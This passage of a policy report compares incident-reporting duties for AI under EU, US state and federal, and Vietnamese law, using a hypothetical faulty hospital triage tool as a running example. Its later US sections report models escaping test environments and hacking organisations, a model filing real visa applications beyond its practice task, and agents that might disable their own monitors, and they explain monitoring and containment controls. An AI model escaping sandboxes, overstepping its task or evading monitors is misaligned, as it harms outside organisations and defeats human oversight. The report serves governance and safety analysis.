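- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
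- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* sets the health threshold fairly low. Serious harm to health includes a temporary impairment of a body function, a longer stay in hospital, and medical treatment needed to prevent a lasting injury. An extra night in hospital because of an AI system's wrong ranking could therefore count. For property damage to count as serious, it must leave the item unfit for its purpose and should exceed 5 per cent of the item's purchase price.

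The draft sets a much higher threshold for fundamental rights. It would have companies report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, although the Act does not require a breach to be serious. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission reasonably wants to avoid sending authorities too many minor cases, but a company that knows of one rejected applicant may not know that there are hundreds. The triage tool's worse rankings for older women affected patients at thirty-one hospitals, so they could qualify if they amount to unlawful discrimination.

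#### "Directly or indirectly"

An AI system can cause a serious incident even if a person makes the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

The draft uses the but-for test, and a probable link is enough. Suppose a correct ranking would have cut the patient's wait only to three hours, and she would probably have had the same heart damage. Under this test the tool did not cause the damage, although it could still count as a cause under Wallace and Burnett's wider test. The provider doesn't need to settle the question before reporting, because Article 73 requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely.

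The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. A nurse in a crowded department who accepts a ranking without looking at the patient makes a very predictable mistake, so the company could hardly use it as an excuse.

### Deadlines and when the clock starts

The provider must report as soon as it has established that a causal link between its AI system and the serious incident exists or is reasonably likely. The table shows the final deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The right-hand column gives the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, as act legal summarises them.

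| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

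A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. One form is an operator using the same unlawful practice in at least three countries at once. Under the draft, the event must also be a serious incident. If the thirty-one hospitals were spread over three countries and the rankings broke EU equality law, the company might have two days to report instead of fifteen.

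These limits are short for an investigation, so Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report. Under the draft, if nobody knows after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, the provider should still send an initial report. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, it reports to the authority in the country where the deployer has its place of business.

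The Act is unclear about whose awareness starts the reporting period. Article 73 refers to the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, while the draft mostly counts from the provider's awareness. If the hospital recognises the serious incident on Wednesday and tells the company on Thursday, the two readings differ by only one day. But if the hospital told nobody for three weeks, counting from the hospital's awareness would put the company in breach before it had heard of the patient. It seems fairer to count from the provider's awareness, unless the deployer has taken over the provider's duties because it cannot reach the provider.

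It is also unclear what the provider must be aware of. On Thursday the company may know that a patient was hurt but not that its tool was involved. The draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. A company could delay the last date by investigating slowly, but an authority that has all three can at least see a long gap and ask about it.

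### What providers and deployers must do

Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but these duties start only after it reports the incident, which it might not do for 15 days. The provider must also cooperate with the authorities, and the draft would give it at most 24 hours to respond to them.

Article 20 can require action much sooner. A provider that suspects its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if nobody has been hurt. But a company could argue that a tool with a 5 per cent error rate is still accurate enough to comply.

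Under Article 20(2), a provider that becomes aware that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes, working with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. This duty could apply to Tuesday's near miss, even though the near miss is not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

The hospital has its own duties under Article 26(5). If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed may present such a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The draft gives the hospital 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident.

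The duty to suspend could have prevented Wednesday's injury if the nurse's discovery on Tuesday had reached someone with authority to stop the tool. EU product law defines a product that presents a risk as one whose potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A hospital could therefore argue that the duty, though it looks absolute, doesn't cover a slightly faulty tool if switching it off would be worse for patients, for example by doubling a department's waiting time. The hospital should write down this comparison, because an authority may later disagree.

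### What the authorities can do

A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If a product presents a serious risk, the EU's market surveillance regulation requires the authority to prohibit its sale or, if nothing else will remove the risk, to have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

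These deadlines alone cannot contain an incident. If the company used all 15 days and the authority all seven, the triage tool could run for another 22 days and, at 15 extra errors an hour, misrank almost 8,000 more patients. During those weeks, patients' protection depends on the immediate duties in Articles 20 and 26.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The software company would still report to national authorities, because it built the tool on another company's model. If the laboratory sold its own triage tool,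 it would normally report to the AI Office, unless the tool was a medical device.

The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data. To enforce such measures, the European Union's Omnibus allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover.

Penalties for a missed report are less consistent. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching listed duties, which include the provider's duty to take corrective action and the deployer's duties under Article 26, but not the reporting duty in Article 73. Member states must decide how to punish a provider that fails to report to a national authority. For systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus allows these fines for a breach of any applicable provision, listed or not.

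### Overlap with other reporting rules

Several EU laws already require companies to report serious failures. To reduce duplicate reports, the AI Act narrows or removes its own duty for some systems:

| Type of high-risk system | What the provider reports under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Annex III system whose provider has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law | Only breaches of fundamental rights |
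| Medical device, or a safety component of one | Only breaches of fundamental rights |
| Other products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys | All serious incidents, sometimes in addition to a report under the product's own law |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | Nothing |

The second row probably applies to the triage tool, since software that ranks patients by medical urgency is likely to be a medical device. The company would then report Wednesday's injury under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. That law generally allows 15 days, but only ten after a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health. The AI Act would require a second report if the tool discriminated unlawfully against older women. Two authorities might therefore receive reports about the same fault, and each would need the other's information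 to understand it.

The draft applies the first row to energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure, and to financial firms. The cybersecurity law NIS2 and a separate law on critical entities require reports from the infrastructure sectors, and DORA covers financial firms. For example, an AI system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage might factor in household income and repeatedly cut off poor areas. The draft would have the provider report the discrimination under the AI Act.

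This reading may leave a gap. Article 73(9) relieves a provider only if that provider has an equivalent duty, but the draft appears to relieve every system used in the sector. A software firm that sells a control system to an electricity company may have no duty under NIS2. If its system permanently destroyed a substation, the electricity company would report the outage, but the firm that understands the software might not have to report anything. Under another part of the draft, however, providers should also treat irreversible disruptions that they or their customers have reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act. The final guidance needs to resolve this contradiction.

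The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B after the Commission wrote the draft, so Article 73 will not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### The most capable general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's development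 or use, so a failure during testing may count even if no customer has used the model.

This duty applied from 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. In the hospital's case, the laboratory could therefore have to report under the AI Act in December 2026, while the software company and the hospital do not. This assumes that the laboratory's model is in the top group and contributed to the injury, and that somebody tells the laboratory about the injury.

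The fixed deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the code of practice, not from Article 55 itself. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

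The first report must contain what the provider knows about:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its involvement;
- what the provider has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed. It also covers related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. The provider must keep the records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission issued a form with fields for this information, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose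 AI models* (2025).

The 60-day limit starts only when the incident is "resolved". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines this as when the company has taken measures to put right the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. An incident can therefore stay open for a year without breaching the limit. The four-weekly updates would show the delay, but they do not require the company to resolve the incident sooner.

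The voluntary code also leaves doubt about which incidents companies must report. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. A break-in may injure nobody, damage no property and cause no irreversible disruption, so it might not involve any of the four harms in Article 3(49). The code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025.

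The Commission has begun using its powers to request information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It is a little worrying that the Commission had to ask how many there were, though some may have fallen below the reporting threshold. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups urge the EU to develop the capacity to verify what companies report about themselves.

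### How the six steps appear in EU law

The table compares the six steps of incident response with the two sets of duties. "Implied" means a company could hardly meet another duty without taking the step.

| Step | High-risk systems | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Ordered: the provider must assess the risk | Ordered: Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks |
| Contain | Ordered: the deployer must suspend a risky system, and the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall one that breaks the Act | Implied by the duty to reduce systemic risks |
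| Investigate | Ordered, without delay | Implied by Article 55; the code requires a root cause analysis |
| Remediate | Ordered for the system; absent for the people harmed | Implied by Article 55; the code expects companies to put right the harm, if possible |
| Communicate | Ordered towards authorities and, in some cases, deployers; no general duty to tell victims or the public | Ordered towards authorities; no duty to tell victims |
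| Review | Implied by the duties to monitor systems and keep risk assessments up to date | Implied by the duty to keep assessing systemic risks |

The Act's strongest requirements for stopping and correcting a system apply to high-risk systems, and both the hospital and the company have a role in meeting them. Its requirements for general-purpose models focus more on information. Article 55 requires the laboratory to report possible corrective measures but doesn't explicitly require it to suspend the model.

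Neither set of duties sets a specific test for returning a repaired system to use. The closest equivalent for high-risk systems is the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", generally a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that may affect compliance. Retraining the model might count, but restoring last week's instructions probably would not. Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the assessment themselves, so unless medical-device law requires an outside check, the company that released the faulty update would also decide whether its repair was good enough.

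## What do United States federal and state authorities require?

No US federal law sets out what a company must do after an AI incident. California requires developers of the most capable models to report a few kinds of very serious incident, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a similar framework in Illinois. Federal agencies have published much more detailed advice, but companies don't have to follow it.

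### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework.

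The duty to report applies to a "critical safety incident", which the act defines as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
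3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth kind can occur without any harm. The theft of an entire model would not have to be reported unless somebody was hurt, whereas the EU's code of practice requires signatories to report such a theft within five days.

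The hospital's case would fall well outside SB 53. The software company trained no frontier model. The laboratory may have trained one, but nobody stole it or lost control of it. Even if the wrong rankings had killed a hundred patients, the laboratory would probably have had nothing to report, because the deaths would have come from ordinary error, not from a weapon, a crime or a model escaping control.

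Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline could help contain an incident, because emergency services may be able to protect people while it is still going on, although SB 53 gives them no power to switch off the model.

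The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to give the cause or propose a repair. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, according to the bill's official digest, which the law firm Sidley reproduces. The Office must restrict access to reports about internal use to staff who specifically need them. It must also report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first report due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

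The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest laboratories it is a far smaller share. The risk to their reputation probably matters more than the fine.

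#### Does SB 53 require anything beyond a report?

SB 53 regulates incident response indirectly, through a framework that each large developer must publish. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must follow it, and the attorney general can penalise the company for failing to. The law doesn't directly order a developer to stop an incident, find its cause or repair the model.

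The strength of this duty therefore depends on what the company wrote. If its framework commits it to suspending an affected model within an hour, it must do so, but a commitment to take "appropriate steps" obliges it to do almost nothing specific. The company can weaken its commitment later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check the results. The argument is that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. This is a good reason not to specify in a statute which filter to install or how to retrain a model, but a weaker one for leaving out a duty to stop continuing harm. A law can require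 that result without prescribing the method, as Vietnam's does in a single sentence.

#### The next steps of November 2026

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for a stronger law, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. Four of them bear on incidents:

- The state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
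- Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

Another proposal would let California cap the use of AI systems to design their successors. Governor Gavin Newsom has already signed two laws that set up part of the oversight system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

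The recommendations are not binding. The legislature would have to pass most of them, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor. The shutdown power would be the first in the United States aimed specifically at dangerous AI models. It would need careful drafting, because an order to shut down the laboratory's model would also switch off the triage tool at every hospital that uses it. Before using the power, the state would need to know who depends on a model and what they would do without it.

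### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act was amended after it passed, so older summaries of it are often out of date. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. According to a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

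The amendments make New York's act similar to California's. Both laws divide developers into two tiers, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that New York reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The laws differ mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
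| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The shorter deadline will probably matter outside New York too. Both laws cover similar incidents, so a laboratory subject to both will have to report them within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws.

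New York also makes it harder for developers to delay reporting by investigating slowly. The act's supporters say in the New York State Senate's December 2025 statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered only odd log entries until its engineers finished their analysis.

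But the amendments also narrowed the act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered events that injured nobody if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's parameters, or a critical failure of technical controls. The final act follows California's list, under which most such events must be reported only if someone is hurt. New York's reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's, but the final act will produce fewer reports than the June version would have.

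Like SB 53, the RAISE Act leaves containment and repair to each company's framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department already regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers in some detail, and could perhaps use its new powers to specify what a framework must contain about incidents.

### The White House's demand

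The strongest federal statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Hoefer reports that within days the task force told AI developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to remedy the harm quickly. Immediate disclosure is stricter than either state's deadline, and neither state explicitly requires a developer to remedy harm.

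The task force's demand is not legally binding by itself. A federal body can bind private companies only under powers that Congress has granted, usually by issuing a formal regulation, and a task force's public statement is not a regulation. A developer that waited a month to disclose an incident would not break the law just by failing to meet the demand.

The demand may still influence companies. The federal government buys AI systems and can write reporting terms into its contracts. Attorney General Blanche's December memorandum showed that federal prosecutors have begun to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their systems did. A company that chooses to report must be truthful, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if the statement is voluntary.

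The task force first met formally in mid-October. It gave Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, the job of creating a process by which laboratories would tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Hoefer, the task force is considering a wide range of incidents, including "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Michael will have to decide which incidents count, how long companies have to report them, who else sees the reports, and whether anyone checks that the company has remedied the harm. Without that check, the process would implement only half of what the task force demanded.

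### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could turn some of this into law through the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, the bill would require certain large developers to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits, carry out continuing assessments and report serious safety incidents.

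The bill is not yet law. RadarFirst expects Congress to keep debating the thresholds, definitions, deadlines and penalties, which determine whether a reporting duty has any effect. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

Congress must also decide whether the act would pre-empt, or replace, state laws. If it did, and its reporting threshold were higher than California's, developers could have fewer duties than they do now. Even without pre-emption, SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own reporting rules.

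### The federal Key Practices

The most detailed US guidance on AI incidents is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, listed here by stage:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown |
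| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before a restart |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public |

The guidance followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, so the agencies wrote mainly for those who train or evaluate such agents. Hale adds that models not yet released, or running with reduced safeguards, are especially concerning. The practices "may also apply" to deployers, and NSA (2026) goes further by strongly encouraging all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

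#### What counts as a control incident

An agent can cause a control incident by breaching limits that were never written down, because the full definition covers "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

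A control incident originates in the AI system itself, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. In Hoefer's example, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August 2026. Nobody hacked the model, and the department's systems were never compromised, but the model clearly departed from its assigned task. It is debatable whether 20 unprocessed applications were "significant". In California the episode would almost certainly not be reportable, because nobody was hurt.

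NSA's press release describes control incidents differently from the guidance, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Its wording, read literally, would exclude an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a laboratory, which the guidance includes. It would also include an agent that obeyed an attacker's hidden command, because the user didn't intend that, but the guidance treats such an action as instructed. A company that wants to adopt the practices should use the guidance's definition.

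#### Practices 1 and 2: preparing

Practice 1 has ten technical measures, most of which limit what an agent can access. The first is "least privilege", which means giving an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires. An agent that repairs a billing program needs the program's code and a set of tests, but not the customers' records. Under this principle, the coding agent at PocketOS would not have had access to the key to the live database.

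Where possible, developers should restrict network access to a strict allowlist, so that the agent can connect only to addresses approved in advance. They should route the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. An allowlist would probably have prevented the visa applications, because there was no reason to approve the State Department's live website for a practice exercise. It is less effective when the task needs a site where anyone can post, such as a public code library, because the agent could use that site to send data out or leave messages. Developers should also confine communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents can't coordinate without permission.

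A company can also give its agents instructions that clearly state the scope and limits of the task. Written limits help investigators after an incident, even though they don't stop an agent that ignores them. If the instructions for the practice form had forbidden any contact with live websites, it would be clear that the model had broken a rule. When instructions are vague, the company has to rely on the word "implicit" in the definition, and may be tempted to decide that no rule existed.

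The remaining measures include ordinary good engineering, as well as the automatic blocks and adversarial tests that support containment. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, security teams should assess the model together with its harness, the host computer and the wider network. Each of these layers can block unauthorised internet access or detect abnormal behaviour, so a failure in one does not necessarily lead to an escape.

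Practice 2 covers people and procedures, including drills, severity scores and a channel for reports from outsiders. The severity scores will be the hardest part, because the agencies list them as future work and haven't yet supplied a scale. Until they do, two laboratories could grade the same escape quite differently.

The agencies also want developers to work with independent outside auditors who can assess their controls and monitoring. Critics quoted by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident-response firms. After an escape, a developer is likely to need both a security firm, which knows how to trace an intrusion through network logs, and an AI evaluator, which is better placed to work out why an agent attempted it. An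 audit by either is of little use if the developer can decide which findings to publish.

#### Practices 3 and 4: detecting

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. None of the later steps can begin until somebody notices an incident. The summer's escapes show the need for both practices. Johnson writes that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened unnoticed.

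Monitoring is difficult because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. At five minutes each, checking the 1,000 false alarms would take about 83 hours a day, or the full working day of about ten people. If the agents also took two dangerous actions that day, the reviewers would have to find two real alarms among a thousand false ones. Developers therefore use other AI systems to do the checking, and following the agencies' warning against relying on those systems alone takes a lot of staff time.

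The guidance recommends monitoring tools that are separate from the agents' environment and can detect a model using tools or privileges it shouldn't have. Separation matters because an agent that can exploit a weakness in its test environment may also be able to switch off a monitor running there. Hoefer reports that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs for a similar reason.

Validation means checking that the monitors catch what they should. Using two monitors helps if they fail for different reasons. For example, if one misses 20 per cent of dangerous actions, the other misses 10 per cent, and their failures are independent, both miss the same action only 2 per cent of the time. But if both are built on the same language model, they may miss the same actions, and the second might then catch almost nothing that the first missed. Combining an AI monitor with a simple rule, such as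 an alarm for any connection to an unapproved address, is likely to work better than combining two similar AI monitors.

#### Practice 9: notifying the government

Practice 9, under which companies notify the three agencies, covers much more than the state laws do because it includes near misses and other events in which nobody was hurt. But reporting is voluntary, and the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the strongest reasons not to report. If only careful companies report, the government may conclude that careful companies have the most incidents.

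Notifying the three agencies doesn't replace a report to a state. From January 2027, a laboratory with a very serious incident might have to report to both California and New York, and could also notify the federal agencies and use Michael's process once it exists. One standard form that every recipient accepts would save engineers' time in the first days after an incident. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incident response in light of its May workshop on AI incidents, and is considering new material on readiness for model developers.

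### What is binding, and on whom

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the main AI-specific law in force that requires developers to report incidents. It binds perhaps a few dozen companies at most, because it applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few can afford. New York's act will soon bind roughly the same group, so neither law covers ordinary software companies or hospitals.

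Of the six steps, the two state laws directly require only communication, and only with the authorities. They imply some assessment, because a developer must judge how serious an event was to decide whether to report it. No AI-specific rule in either state or at federal level directly requires a developer to contain an incident, investigate its cause, repair the system or review its safeguards afterwards. A large developer must do these things only to the extent that it has promised to in its own framework. These rules also don't require anyone to tell the people harmed.

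Older laws fill some of these gaps in particular industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate the triage tool as a medical device, unless it falls within an exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. If the tool is a device, the hospital must tell the software company about Wednesday's serious injury within ten working days, and the company must generally tell the FDA within 30 days. The company must also report Tuesday's near miss if a repeat of the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Device makers must have procedures for finding and correcting the causes of faults, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A small maker of medical software in the United States can therefore have stricter duties after an incident than the laboratory whose model it uses.

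## What do Vietnam, China and Japan ask for?

Vietnam's AI Law orders the laboratory, the software company, the hospital and the nurse to help deal with a serious incident as well as report it. China orders companies to stop and correct illegal content, and recommends a fuller procedure in a voluntary guide. Japan relies on voluntary guidance about designing AI systems so that staff can see what went wrong and stop only the faulty part.

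### Vietnam's Article 12

Article 12 of *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, the AI law that Vietnam's National Assembly (Quốc hội) passed in December 2025, applies to a shop's chatbot as well as to an emergency department's triage tool. It doesn't limit its duties by how a system is used or how capable a model is, as the EU does, or by how much computing went into a model, as California does. The law exempts only AI activities that serve defence, security or cryptography alone.

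| Party | What Article 12 orders after a serious incident |
|---|---|
| Developer and provider | Urgently apply technical measures to repair, suspend or recall the system, and notify the authority at the same time |
| Deployer and user | Record the incident, give notice promptly and cooperate in the repair |
| Authority | Receive and verify the report and guide the response; if necessary, order suspension, recall or reassessment |

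In Vietnam, the words "at the same time" mean that a provider cannot leave the tool running until the report is finished, or wait to report until the tool is repaired. Under the EU's Article 73, by contrast, the duties to investigate and correct begin only after the report, which may take 15 days.

Article 12 sets no time limit in hours for "urgently", and the company may choose between repair, suspension and recall. It could therefore keep the tool running while its engineers work on a fix, unless the authority intervenes. The article also gives the developer and the provider the same duty without specifying who acts first. Each might wait for the other, so the laboratory and the company should agree on the order before an incident.

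English translations of Vietnam's definition of "serious incident" differ on near misses. The government portal's version covers an event that "poses a risk" of significant harm, while Việt Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026) uses "is likely to cause", which is a higher threshold. The Vietnamese phrase, "có nguy cơ gây ra", is closer to "poses a risk", so Tuesday's near miss has a good chance of qualifying.

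The duty on users is unusually wide. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever is a user under the law, and so must in principle record and report a serious incident. Authorities seem unlikely to enforce this. Article 14 is more practical for high-risk systems because it requires users to tell the deployer. A nurse, for example, would have to tell the hospital, which would need someone to receive the report.

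#### Finding the cause and paying for the harm

During an inspection, companies must hand over the technical files, logs and training data that officials need to find the cause of an incident or decide who was responsible. An inspector could therefore check whether the laboratory's data contained too few older women with heart disease. A separate, narrower duty to explain how a high-risk system works does not cover source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters.

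Article 29 also requires the deployer to compensate the injured person if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it properly. The deployer is exempt if the victim's intentional fault caused all the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. So the patient could claim from the hospital she visited without first proving which company in the supply chain was at fault. The EU's AI Act leaves compensation to other laws.

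The hospital can recover the money from the company or the laboratory only if it has an agreement with them. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get one, and would then pay for a fault it could not have repaired. The law encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance but does not require it.

#### When the duties begin

The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but it gives providers and deployers of systems already in use more time to comply. They have until 1 September 2027 for systems in health care, education or finance, and until 1 March 2027 for others. If the triage tool was in use before March 2026, the company and the hospital may not yet have to follow Article 12. The authority can still suspend or end the use of an older system if it finds that the system could cause serious damage.

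Read literally, the grace period covers only providers and deployers, so the laboratory gets no extra time as a developer, though it would be odd to bind the laboratory before the company that sells the tool. Vietnam's National Assembly left the details of administrative fines to the government, so the AI Law does not specify how much a company would pay for ignoring Article 12.

### Decree 142 and its deadlines

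The government issued Decree 142, which fills in many of the law's practical details, on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day. The fullest English account of its incident rules is the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). It lists incidents involving death, serious effects on health, significant property damage, serious infringements of rights, or disruption to public services, essential services, national security or public order. Providers and deployers must then do three things:

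- send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent, or within five working days if it is serious but not urgent;
- preserve the relevant logs and data;
- send a follow-up report within 15 days.

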